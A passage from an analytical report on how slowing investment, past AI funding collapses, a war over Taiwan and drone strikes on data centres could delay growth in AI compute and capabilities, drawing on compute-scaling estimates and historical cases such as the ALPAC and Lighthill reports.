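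They do not consider the fit decisive. It covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families, and it does not test the second equation, which is the more doubtful of the two. An appendix adds human researchers to that second equation. With this change, if compute growth halves while OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, horizon growth falls by about 45 percent instead of 50. The same data imply that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, which agrees with other estimates, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

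### The 2025 projection and OpenAI's larger plans

To turn the rule into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by *The Information* in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing after 2030 at the rate planned for 2029–2030, and that chips would keep getting cheaper at the same rate as in the past. On this path, OpenAI's compute stays close to its historical trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly, even though nothing disrupts its planned purchases.

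The delays are still large. AI would complete one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability seven years later than on the simple trend. One-week tasks at 50 percent reliability would come only two years late, because AI makes most of the progress towards them before compute growth slows. Longer tasks and higher reliability are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. Letting ε fall as compute rises fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, and it increases the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

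These dates are already out of date. *The Information*'s headline put OpenAI's computing costs at $350 billion. In February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion, and by July it had raised its projection to $750 billion by 2030, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A July presentation put the total at $856 billion, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The totals may not cover the same years or expenses, but they have clearly risen.

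Because horizon and compute grew at nearly the same rate, twice as much research compute in 2030 would make the horizon that year only about twice as long. If growth slowed afterwards, the later milestones would still be late.

OpenAI may also spend less than it plans. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, added up its disclosed contracts to get $614 billion by 2030, as 杨 (2026) reports in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. His estimate assumes that every contract runs on schedule, so late or cancelled data centres would lower it. The money has to come from customers and investors. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI was on track to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue tripled to $105 billion. After the credit squeeze of autumn 2026, a spending plan is not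 a reliable forecast of actual spending.

### What half the growth would cost

Suppose, for illustration, that the best model has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and the next milestone is 167 hours, about a month of working time. The milestone is 167 ÷ 16 = 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. At a doubling time of four months, AI reaches it in 13.5 months. If compute had been growing fivefold a year and now grows only 2.2-fold, it takes about twice as long to grow by the same factor, so each doubling of the horizon takes eight months and reaching the milestone takes 27 months.

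The answer changes if algorithms do not slow down with compute. Genewein and colleagues put their improvement at about threefold a year. If that continued whatever happened to funding, only the training-compute part of horizon growth would slow:

| Yearly growth in compute | Wait if algorithms slow down too | Wait if algorithms keep improving threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 13.5 months | 13.5 months |
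| 2.2-fold | 27 months | 19 months |
| 1.5-fold | 54 months | 24 months |

The last row roughly represents a case in which spending stops growing and compute rises only because each dollar buys better chips. The delay in that row is more than three years in one column and less than one year in the other. The length of the delay would therefore be very uncertain even if the industry's exact loss of funding were known.

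### Progress without more compute

Recent progress does not fit a strict proportion between compute growth and horizon growth. The horizon went from growing threefold a year to tenfold, which roughly doubled its exponential growth rate, but compute growth did not speed up to match, at least across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. Either the leading developers' research compute grew much faster than chip sales, or something else contributed to the faster horizon growth.

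One possible cause of the recent speed-up is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used little of their compute. *METR time horizons now 10x year* expects progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending. In that case, progress would again depend mainly on growth in compute, and a funding slowdown would delay it more than the past two years suggest.

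The other candidate is AI itself, through a *software intelligence explosion*, which is the runaway improvement that Good described, achieved with better algorithms and no additional hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, takes seriously the objection that testing ideas requires compute, but concludes that there is a good chance compute would not prevent such an explosion. Whitfill and colleagues assume this process does not occur and accept that their model would no longer hold if it began.

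The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

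But the size of the speed-up is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

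METR's finding about compute concerns training runs, C in the model, while algorithmic progress depends on E, the compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this point with a formula by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46 percent, while doubling both labour and compute doubles it. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more compute for experiments. When Tadepalli counts that extra compute, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half.

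By the same formula, if a company lost half its R&D compute, AI would have to make its research labour 1.76 times as productive to keep progress at the old pace. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who use the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. By the formula, such a gain would nearly quadruple the pace of progress even with no extra compute, yet METR measured less than a doubling over the year. The employees may be exaggerating, the gains may be too recent to affect benchmark results, or a shortage of compute may be holding them back.

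OpenAI's researchers valued their tools less. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes a survey in which the median researcher would have given up 30 percent of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount to keep coding agents for three months. Greenblatt's formula converts those answers to only 17 and 32 percent more progress. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. They completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

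AI assistance at this level could make up for a moderate cut in compute, but probably not for several years of lost growth. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. Before current AI agents existed, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that better hardware and algorithms would help but were unlikely to offset a compute slowdown fully. That still seems right for the next year or two. If agents take over most research, algorithms could improve more than threefold a year, and the right-hand column of the table would then be too pessimistic.

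### When researchers would notice

A funding slowdown affects researchers only gradually because data centres take time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) estimates that buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and building a site costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. Spending around $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years to build.

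Much of the computing capacity due in 2027 is therefore already funded. A developer that fails to borrow in late 2026 is more likely to run short of computing power in 2028 than in 2027, and if lenders return, it will face the same wait for the chips it then orders. Because of this delay, chip sales in 2026 are a poor guide to the funding shortage. The total computing power of the Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters, according to Epoch AI, but customers had ordered those chips long before.

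Epoch AI expects lead times to slow growth even when borrowing is easy. Investors will fund expansion one step at a time, rather than a thousandfold increase at once, and wait to see what the resulting products can earn before funding the next step. Larger steps take longer to build, with every tenfold increase in compute adding about a year. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but with longer waits it would take until about 2035.

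The estimate of a year per tenfold increase is rough, and the true figure could be as low as four months. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects normally take one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government that wanted faster construction could shorten the process further. Investors might also learn to use benchmarks to predict returns, without waiting for a product. Epoch AI thinks none of this will prevent a slowdown.

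Chips that a company already owns keep working when investment falls. If its stock of chips grew 2.2-fold last year, it bought about 55 percent of them in that year. If it then bought the same number every year, its stock would grow by 55 percent, then 35 percent, then 26 percent, ignoring chips that wear out. Even if it bought none, experiments on the existing chips would still produce better algorithms, although in the second equation each year's percentage gain would be smaller than the last. A bankruptcy might not idle the chips either, since lenders who seize them will want to rent them out. The company can also devote more of its chips to training, though this leaves fewer for experiments or paying customers. Epoch AI estimated that developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years in this way.

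Disappointing returns could slow investment for much longer than a temporary rise in interest rates would. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the compute cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million and expected the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. They warn that if such spending failed to produce revenue, companies might cut it sharply, which would substantially slow the fivefold yearly growth in training compute and make further gains depend more on algorithms. Slower improvement could in turn slow revenue growth, making the next round harder to fund. Companies might also cut back even if their models improved as expected. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 although the model had improved about as much as expected from its extra compute.

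Bengio and colleagues include scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In one, progress stalls, which a large drop in investment could cause. AI systems can then do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help. In another, rapid progress continues, and AI systems complete many professional tasks that take a month. The OECD considers both scenarios plausible.

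A funding slowdown would delay the use of existing capabilities less than the development of new ones. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if investment stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would cut the compute cost of a given AI task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They assume that algorithms will keep improving as they have in the past, but the cost would fall more slowly if researchers also ran short of compute.

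## What earlier funding collapses did to AI and other technologies

AI research has lost much of its funding twice, first between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s and again from about 1987. Researchers call these periods *AI winters*. Both times the technology had disappointed its funders, so the length of a winter overstates how much a shortage of money would delay a technology that works. The winters are better evidence of who continues the research after the main funder leaves, and with what resources.

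### Machine translation after 1966

In the 1950s and early 1960s the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA paid for research on translating Russian documents by computer. In 1964 a joint group from the three agencies appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to judge whether the work was worth its cost. The committee reported in November 1966. According to *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996), it found no shortage of human translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month. The Air Force waited at least 65 days for documents it sent to outside translators, but 109 days for those it put through its own machine, mainly because people had to correct the output and produce the final documents. The committee concluded that there was no useful machine translation and no prospect of it. It recommended research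 on linguistics and on tools for human translators instead.

The report put government spending at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation received closer to $12–13 million, because the total included work abroad, unrelated linguistics and military grants that mostly paid for computer equipment. Most of this support disappeared for about twenty years, though Wayne State University continued its project until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. The German company Siemens paid to revive the Texas project in 1978. The Air Force used machine translation throughout this period, and researchers in Europe and Japan kept making progress. Hutchins's *Machine Translation* dates the field's general revival to the 1980s.

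The ALPAC report caused only part of the decline, since several projects had already ended. Georgetown University, whose system the committee criticised, had received no funding since 1963. But the report also persuaded other scientists that machine translation was hopeless, and for years researchers kept quiet about their interest in it. That probably explains why a modest saving had such a long effect.

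### The Lighthill report and British AI

British AI depended on the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, to review the field. The two main groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex, according to an overview published with Lighthill (1973). The AI pioneer John McCarthy pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. Lighthill charged the council for 39 days' work. He reported that AI had nowhere had the impact its founders had promised. One obstacle was the *combinatorial explosion*, in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows so quickly with the size of the problem that a faster computer hardly helps. He was especially critical of robotics. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council had steered this apparently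 independent report from the start.

The government then ended support for AI at most British universities. Bundy, who had joined Edinburgh in 1971, recalls in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the reduction was drastic, though its size in pounds is unclear. AI research at Edinburgh survived, and in 1982 Lighthill claimed that the reorganisation after his report had helped it to flourish. But Lighthill had a reputation to defend, and in the same year two Cambridge academics recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the group was short of both.

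### The American cuts of the 1970s

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) provided most of the money for AI in the United States. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Department of Defense from funding basic research without a direct military use. Congress repealed it the next year, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). DARPA's total funding, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily from 1970 to 1976.

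George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, held the budget of its computing office flat and demanded practical results. Basic research's share of the office's money fell from about 60 percent at the start of the decade to about 40 percent under Heilmeier. He funded applications, including a simulated Navy command centre and computers designed for AI programs. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) finds that DARPA's AI funding for its three main university centres, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, did not fall much. At these centres, the "winter" was largely a change in what researchers could work on. Some groups did suffer badly, such as the robotics researchers at the Stanford Research Institute.

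Speech recognition lost its DARPA funding. From 1971 DARPA spent $3 million a year on a five-year programme to build systems that understood continuous speech, and it planned to fund another five years. One system, HARPY, came close to the targets or beat them, but DARPA and the researchers had never agreed how to test it. DARPA cancelled the second five years and did not return to speech on a large scale until 1984. IBM continued the research in the meantime and hired James and Janet Baker, who had worked on the DARPA programme at Carnegie Mellon. The Bakers later founded Dragon Systems, which released a successful dictation program in 1997.

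DARPA's absence probably delayed that product by much less than eight years. The Bakers' program at IBM took about an hour to decode one sentence, so even a generously funded team would have had to wait for faster computers.

### Lisp machines and Strategic Computing

Much of the money returned in 1983, when DARPA announced Strategic Computing and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. The programme covered speech, vision, faster computers and *expert systems*, which apply rules collected from human specialists. Federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Private investors followed, and several companies sold Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run Lisp, the programming language AI researchers preferred.

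The Lisp machine market collapsed first. Product revenue at Symbolics, the leading maker, fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $55.6 million in fiscal 1988. In January 1988 the Los Angeles Times reported that the company would lay off about a tenth of its 730 employees. Co-founder Dan Weinreb, quoted in lemonodor's *Why Did Symbolics Fail?* (2007), explained that ordinary workstations had come to run Lisp well enough for most purposes. Investors lost their money, but researchers could run the same programs on cheaper machines.

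DARPA's cuts began after Jack Schwartz took over its computing office in September 1987. He thought that AI still lacked both the computing power and the basic ideas it needed, and that more money could not produce those ideas. Roland and Shiman report that the office's spending on AI and robotics fell by about a third, from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Funding for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990, and Schwartz ended the programme's self-driving military vehicle.

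Schwartz did increase the budgets for speech recognition and for Carnegie Mellon's experimental self-driving van, and he started new programmes in machine learning and in neural networks, the approach behind today's models. He also favoured parallel computers, which divide a calculation among many processors. DARPA restored much of the basic AI funding for 1991. Companies kept using expert systems, and by 1997 more than 12,000 were in service, according to the National Research Council.

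For most of this history, slow computers held AI back at least as much as small budgets did. Roland and Shiman cite an estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second, while a computer of the late 1970s managed about 2 × 10⁷, about 50 billion times fewer. Estimates for the brain are very rough, but all of them imply an enormous gap. The gap kept shrinking through both AI winters because customers outside AI paid for better computers. The personal computer industry eventually spent far more on research and development than the $1 billion DARPA had committed to Strategic Computing.

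### The telecoms bust and the end of Apollo

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, expecting internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. Lenders and shareholders paid for nearly all of the fibre. Global Crossing, which had built an undersea network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Construction of new long-distance routes nearly stopped for several years.

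The fibre stayed in the ground and under the sea. A Singaporean company bought 61.5 percent of Global Crossing for $250 million, and could charge customers much less than the original owners had needed to. Operators could also multiply the capacity of old fibre by replacing the equipment at its ends. Internet traffic kept growing, and video services that started a few years later probably benefited from the cheap capacity. The bust delayed further construction but may have brought forward some of the uses the fibre was built for.

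The Apollo programme, which landed twelve Americans on the Moon, had no revenue and a single customer, the US government. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at over 4 percent in 1966 and was about 1 percent by 1975. NASA stopped ordering Saturn V rockets after the fifteenth and cancelled the last three planned landings. The final crew left the Moon in December 1972, and astronauts could not travel that far again for more than fifty years.

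The main obstacle to further trips to the Moon was that nobody else wanted to pay for them. The production lines had also closed and the workforce had dispersed. Four decades later, NASA engineers took apart a surviving engine and found that workers had adapted it by hand in ways the drawings did not record. Scientific knowledge was not the obstacle. The National Research Council describes Apollo as mainly an engineering project that drew on established science, unlike Strategic Computing, which needed fundamental advances.

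AI software would be easier to recover than a Moon rocket because copies of it would survive. The skills needed to make the most advanced chips could be lost, as some of the Apollo engine builders' skills were.

### What is different now

In the past, a new DARPA director or a single report could cut most of a field's funding. Today's developers raise money from many shareholders and lenders in several countries, so a complete withdrawal is much less likely. But private investors can lose confidence within weeks, as they did with CoreWeave in October 2026, whereas Strategic Computing's AI budget took about two years to fall by a third. Private investors may also return sooner than the agencies that funded machine translation, because they only need to expect a profit, not reverse an official verdict.

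Revenue makes an even bigger difference. At its peak, Symbolics sold about $100 million of products a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $81 billion in October 2026, around 800 times as much before adjusting for inflation. If outside funding stopped, developers could still serve customers and pay for some research, as long as revenue covered their running costs. Their compute would then keep growing, but slowly. In the earlier worked example, a halt in spending growth delayed AI that can do month-long tasks by ten months to three and a half years. A winter of ten years or more would probably happen only if customers left too, most likely because the models had stopped improving or had turned out to save them little money.

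Today's debts could make the first few years after a funding collapse worse. University researchers never had to repay a DARPA grant, but a neocloud must pay its lenders before it buys more chips, even if its sales are growing. Bankruptcy eventually removes this burden, and a buyer who gets a data centre for a fraction of what it cost can rent it out cheaply, as the new owners of Global Crossing did with fibre. If the buyers are AI developers or their suppliers, research could recover well before the original lenders recoup their losses.

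Buyers would have to act quickly, because chips lose value much faster than fibre. If the computation a dollar buys keeps growing 1.5-fold a year, $1 billion of chips could be matched by about $300 million of new ones after three years, and by about $130 million after five. Old chips also use more electricity for the same work, so at some point running them costs more than replacing them. Cheap chips from failed companies could therefore cushion a slump that lasts two or three years, but not one that lasts ten.

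The buildings and power connections would still be useful. A developer that took over an empty site with working power could skip most of the two to three years that Epoch AI estimates it takes to build a large data centre, and would only have to wait for chips. So a long slump would waste much of the money spent on chips, but the industry would not have to start over.

Another AI winter could slow hardware progress more than the earlier ones did. Computers kept improving through those winters because people bought them for other purposes, but AI companies are now among the chip industry's most important customers. If they stopped buying, chipmakers would have less money and less reason to develop the next generation of chips. The 1.5-fold yearly improvement might then slow just when developers could afford fewer chips, and researchers who lost funding could no longer count on much better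 hardware when funding returned.

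## How war could cut the supply of chips and computing power

Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims. A war there would disrupt production and shipping, reducing the supply of new chips to almost every AI developer at once, however much money they had. War can also destroy chips that developers already have. In 2026, Iranian and Ukrainian drones put data centres out of action for months, although only a few companies lost much computing power.

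### How much comes from Taiwan

AI models run on logic chips, which do the calculations, and memory chips, which hold the data. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62 percent, based on factory capacity in 2024. Centrum.cz's *Washington už nevěří na invazi na Tchaj-wan v roce 2027* gives more than 90 percent of production. The two sources probably define "most advanced" differently. The higher figure may be closer for AI, because Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC earns 70 percent of the world's revenue from making chips to other companies' designs.

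### From a blockade to a shortage

China could begin, without firing a shot, by announcing that ships bound for Taiwan must pass a Chinese customs inspection and sending its coast guard to enforce this, with the navy waiting nearby. It might stop only some ships. A full blockade would keep chips from leaving and would cut off the raw materials and imported energy that Taiwan depends on. Bloomberg Economics expects the world's chip inventories to run out within weeks. Factories left idle for lack of materials could need months to resume exports after the blockade ended.

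An invasion of Taiwan would probably start with missile strikes. Many military targets there are close to economic centres, so even accurate missiles could damage chip factories. Cyberattacks could cut off the factories' power and water, and engineers might refuse to work under fire.

Even if China captured the factories intact, the supply would not be restored. Continuum Economics expects Western sanctions after a blockade and harsher ones after an invasion. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) argues that sanctions would shut down most of the world's AI chip production even if the invasion did not lead to a wider war. The factories use Dutch, Japanese and American machines that need regular servicing and parts, so China could not easily keep them running even for its own developers.

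Bloomberg Economics assumes that a war between the United States and China would stop all trade between them, and that China would also stop exporting its own chips. China has 32 percent of the world's capacity to make older types of chips. Losing these exports would affect AI because a server needs many cheap chips as well as a few expensive ones. Bloomberg Economics estimates that production of advanced electronics outside China would fall by 60 percent in a blockade and 75 percent in a war.

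The supply of AI chips could fall by less than total advanced chipmaking capacity, because AI companies can outbid phone makers and governments can give them priority. If AI chips normally take up 30 percent of the world's advanced capacity and 38 percent of the total survives, the remaining factories could in principle make as many AI chips as before by making little else. But engineers design each chip for one manufacturer's process, and redesigning it for another can take more than a year. The finished processor also needs fast memory, most of which comes from South Korea, and Bloomberg Economics assumes that a war would disrupt South Korean ports too.

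Bloomberg Economics estimates these losses of output in the first year:

| Economy | War between China and the US | Year-long blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |

A war would cost the world an estimated $10.6 trillion and South Korea 23 percent of its output. The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* attributes 15.5 percentage points of South Korea's loss to semiconductors, 6 to trade and 1.5 to finance. These figures may be too high because they are based on a full year of disruption, whereas Bloomberg Economics thinks a few months of fighting is plausible and a blockade would end much sooner than a year. They may also be too low because they leave out Chinese minerals and magnets, and share prices now depend so heavily on optimism about AI that a crash could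 be worse than modeled.

Such a crash would make the funding problems of 2026 worse. A company that had borrowed to build a data centre would owe interest on a building it could not fill with chips. But companies that already owned chips could charge more for them, so a neocloud with a full data centre might do better during a war than before it.

### Factories outside Taiwan

TSMC's first factory in Arizona began mass production in late 2024. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the company planned to start installing machines in its second factory there in the last quarter of 2026 and in a third in September 2027, and that it is preparing the site for a fourth. The second should reach mass production in the second half of 2027, a year earlier than TSMC first planned. If the third takes as long to go from installation to production, it will reach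 mass production in the second half of 2028.

TSMC's early American projects took up to three years to build, but it now needs only four or five quarters to build a factory overseas, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026). Even so, only about 20 percent of its capacity may be outside Taiwan by 2028. TSMC expects about 30 percent of its capacity for its newest generations of chips to be in the United States by 2030. Taiwan's economy minister said in July that American capacity was unlikely ever to match Taiwan's, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

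Some constraints in Arizona would remain even with more money. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026) lists scarce water, a shortage of workers and trouble getting visas for foreign staff. TSMC also wants its Taiwanese suppliers of chemicals and equipment to follow it, which would require changes to regulations. Chips also need packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. Until enough packaging plants open outside Taiwan, a blockade of the island could leave an Arizona factory able to make processors but unable to get them packaged.

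South Korea and Japan are the main alternatives in Asia. Samsung already makes advanced logic chips in South Korea. TSMC's first Japanese factory, which opened in 2024, makes older types of chip, and the Japanese company Rapidus hopes to mass-produce a leading-edge chip from 2027. But these plants are much closer to the likely fighting than Arizona is, and Japan could be drawn into the war because it hosts American forces.

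If the world permanently lost 62 percent of its advanced chipmaking capacity, the remaining 38 percent would have to grow 2.6-fold just to make as many chips a year as before the war. That would take about three years if capacity grew by 40 percent a year, and more than four if it grew by 25 percent.

### The chips developers already have

A halt in production does not affect chips already installed in American or European data centres. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips would have tripled in a year, with factories adding twice the original stock. If a war removes 80 percent of that new supply, factories add only 0.4 times the original stock, and the total ends the year at 1.4 times its original size.

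Without the war, the stock would have reached 1.4 in just under four months, so developers are about eight months behind at the end of the year. If factories add another 0.4 in the second year, the stock reaches 1.8 instead of 9, and developers are almost 18 months behind. The delay grows for as long as the shortage lasts, but developers can still train models at the level they had already reached.

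Under the strict rule that Whitfill and colleagues derived, a time horizon that had been doubling every four months would double about every 13 months during the first year of this shortage. Better algorithms could offset part of this slowdown.

### How likely a war over Taiwan is

William Burns, a former CIA director, said that China's army was meant to be capable of invading Taiwan by 2027, which headlines often presented as a prediction that it would invade that year. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report of 1 October, found that US officials considered an invasion before 2028 unlikely. One reason is China's purge of its generals. Centrum.cz reports that the commission at the head of the armed forces has gone from seven members to two active ones. In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies publicly assessed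 that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification.

*The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) also argues that many observers overstate the danger. But part of the officials' reasoning applies only until 2028. They think China is waiting for Taiwan's presidential election in January of that year, and may consider force if the Democratic Progressive Party, which China regards as separatist, wins again. The local elections of late 2026 did not clearly indicate who will win the presidency. *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that the party made large gains but failed to unseat its opponents in key cities.

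In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics considered more broadly how relations might develop over the next five years. It rated the probability of an invasion that draws in the United States as low for now but rising. It also rated the probability of a total blockade as low, though The Asia Business Daily reports this rating as "very low". It thought the most likely outcome was rising tension without a major crisis. Neither Bloomberg Economics nor the US officials gave percentages. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 30 percent chance that war of any kind would derail transformative AGI by 2043, assuming AGI is otherwise on track.

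A forecast of "an invasion before 2028" is too narrow for judging the risk to AI's chip supply. If China stopped and inspected half the cargo ships leaving Taiwan, chip deliveries would suffer without an invasion or a total blockade. China may be practising for something of this kind. UA.News' *Аналітики припустили навчання Китаю з ізоляції Тайваню* relays a Taipei Times report that American analysts suspected that large undeclared exercises in autumn 2026 simulated cutting the island off. The probability of a disruption to the chip supply must therefore be higher than the probability of an invasion. Any estimate of it also has to cover the years after 2028, when many forecasters expect the most important advances in AI.

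### Data centres under attack

In early March 2026, Iran began striking Gulf states that host American bases, in retaliation for a US-Israeli military campaign. Its drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another drone damaged a facility in Bahrain by striking nearby. AWS confirmed structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. It first estimated that restoring power and connectivity would take "at least a day", according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

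In late October, more than seven months after the first strikes, AWS had still not restored service in Bahrain or parts of the UAE. AWS divides each of its regions into separate zones so that customers can survive the loss of one, but in April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that AWS said on 15 September that it could not recover anything customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Engineers were still working on the other two zones, and AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

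The zones in a region are typically within about 100 kilometres of each other. This separation protects customers against a local fire or a failed generator, but not against an attack on a whole country. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* also reports that renewed drone activity interrupted the repairs. The Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and gas normally passes, was still closed at the end of April. The closure raised energy, shipping and insurance costs, and delayed deliveries of heavy electrical and cooling equipment.

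A long closure of the Strait of Hormuz could also affect chip factories far from the Gulf. Taiwan would have to pay more for imported energy. Qatar, which ships its exports through the strait, is one of the largest producers of helium, a gas that chipmakers use for cooling.

Gulf governments have continued with their AI projects. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that construction on more than $100 billion of projects has gone on without broad stoppages. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a campus that OpenAI and Oracle will operate, were due by the end of 2026. In September, Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030.

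New commitments are less certain. Tahir Gok, a data-centre consultant, said that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about investing further in the region, especially because Iran has threatened companies that work with AI firms it considers complicit in attacks on Iran. The UAE is considering splitting its planned five-gigawatt campus into several sites across the country. Dispersed sites, drone jammers and air defences would make computing safer but more expensive.

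Gulf money also finances AI elsewhere. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in October that his country's major investments were moving forward, though he had reason to reassure his American partners. Saudi Arabia postponed its main investment conference because of attacks by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen aligned with Iran.

The AWS sites provided ordinary cloud services, and their loss did little to slow the most advanced AI. Ukraine's attacks on Russia in October 2026 hit sites more relevant to AI research. Between 8 and 11 October, drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Drones later hit one data centre belonging to the bank Sberbank and another belonging to the social network VKontakte. The Yandex site at Sasovo housed two of the company's three supercomputers for training AI. Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex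 y desató apagones digitales* (2026) reports that the site at Vladimir housed another.

It is unclear how many of these machines survived. Yandex declined to say whether the strike on Sasovo had affected its supercomputers, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). A source told the newspaper Kommersant that replacing the damaged equipment could take up to six months. Most experts cited in ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) expected repairs to take months, if not years. Russia also has more trouble than most countries replacing AI chips, because US export controls bar their sale to Russia.

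Yandex restored most of its critical cloud services within days by moving the work to other sites, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga*. A company can move a taxi app this way because the app needs few chips, but it cannot move a large training run if most of its AI chips were in the buildings that burned. The leading American developers have far more sites than Yandex, most of them thousands of kilometres from any current war, so attacks like these would set them back much less than losing the supply of new chips from Taiwan.

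### War as a spur to research

Governments at war will pay for research that no investor would fund. Physicists published the discovery of nuclear fission in early 1939. In 1942 the US Army took charge of building a bomb, in what became the Manhattan Project, and it tested one in July 1945. The project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and could take materials that other users needed. Copper was scarce, so the Treasury lent the project more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to make electromagnets.

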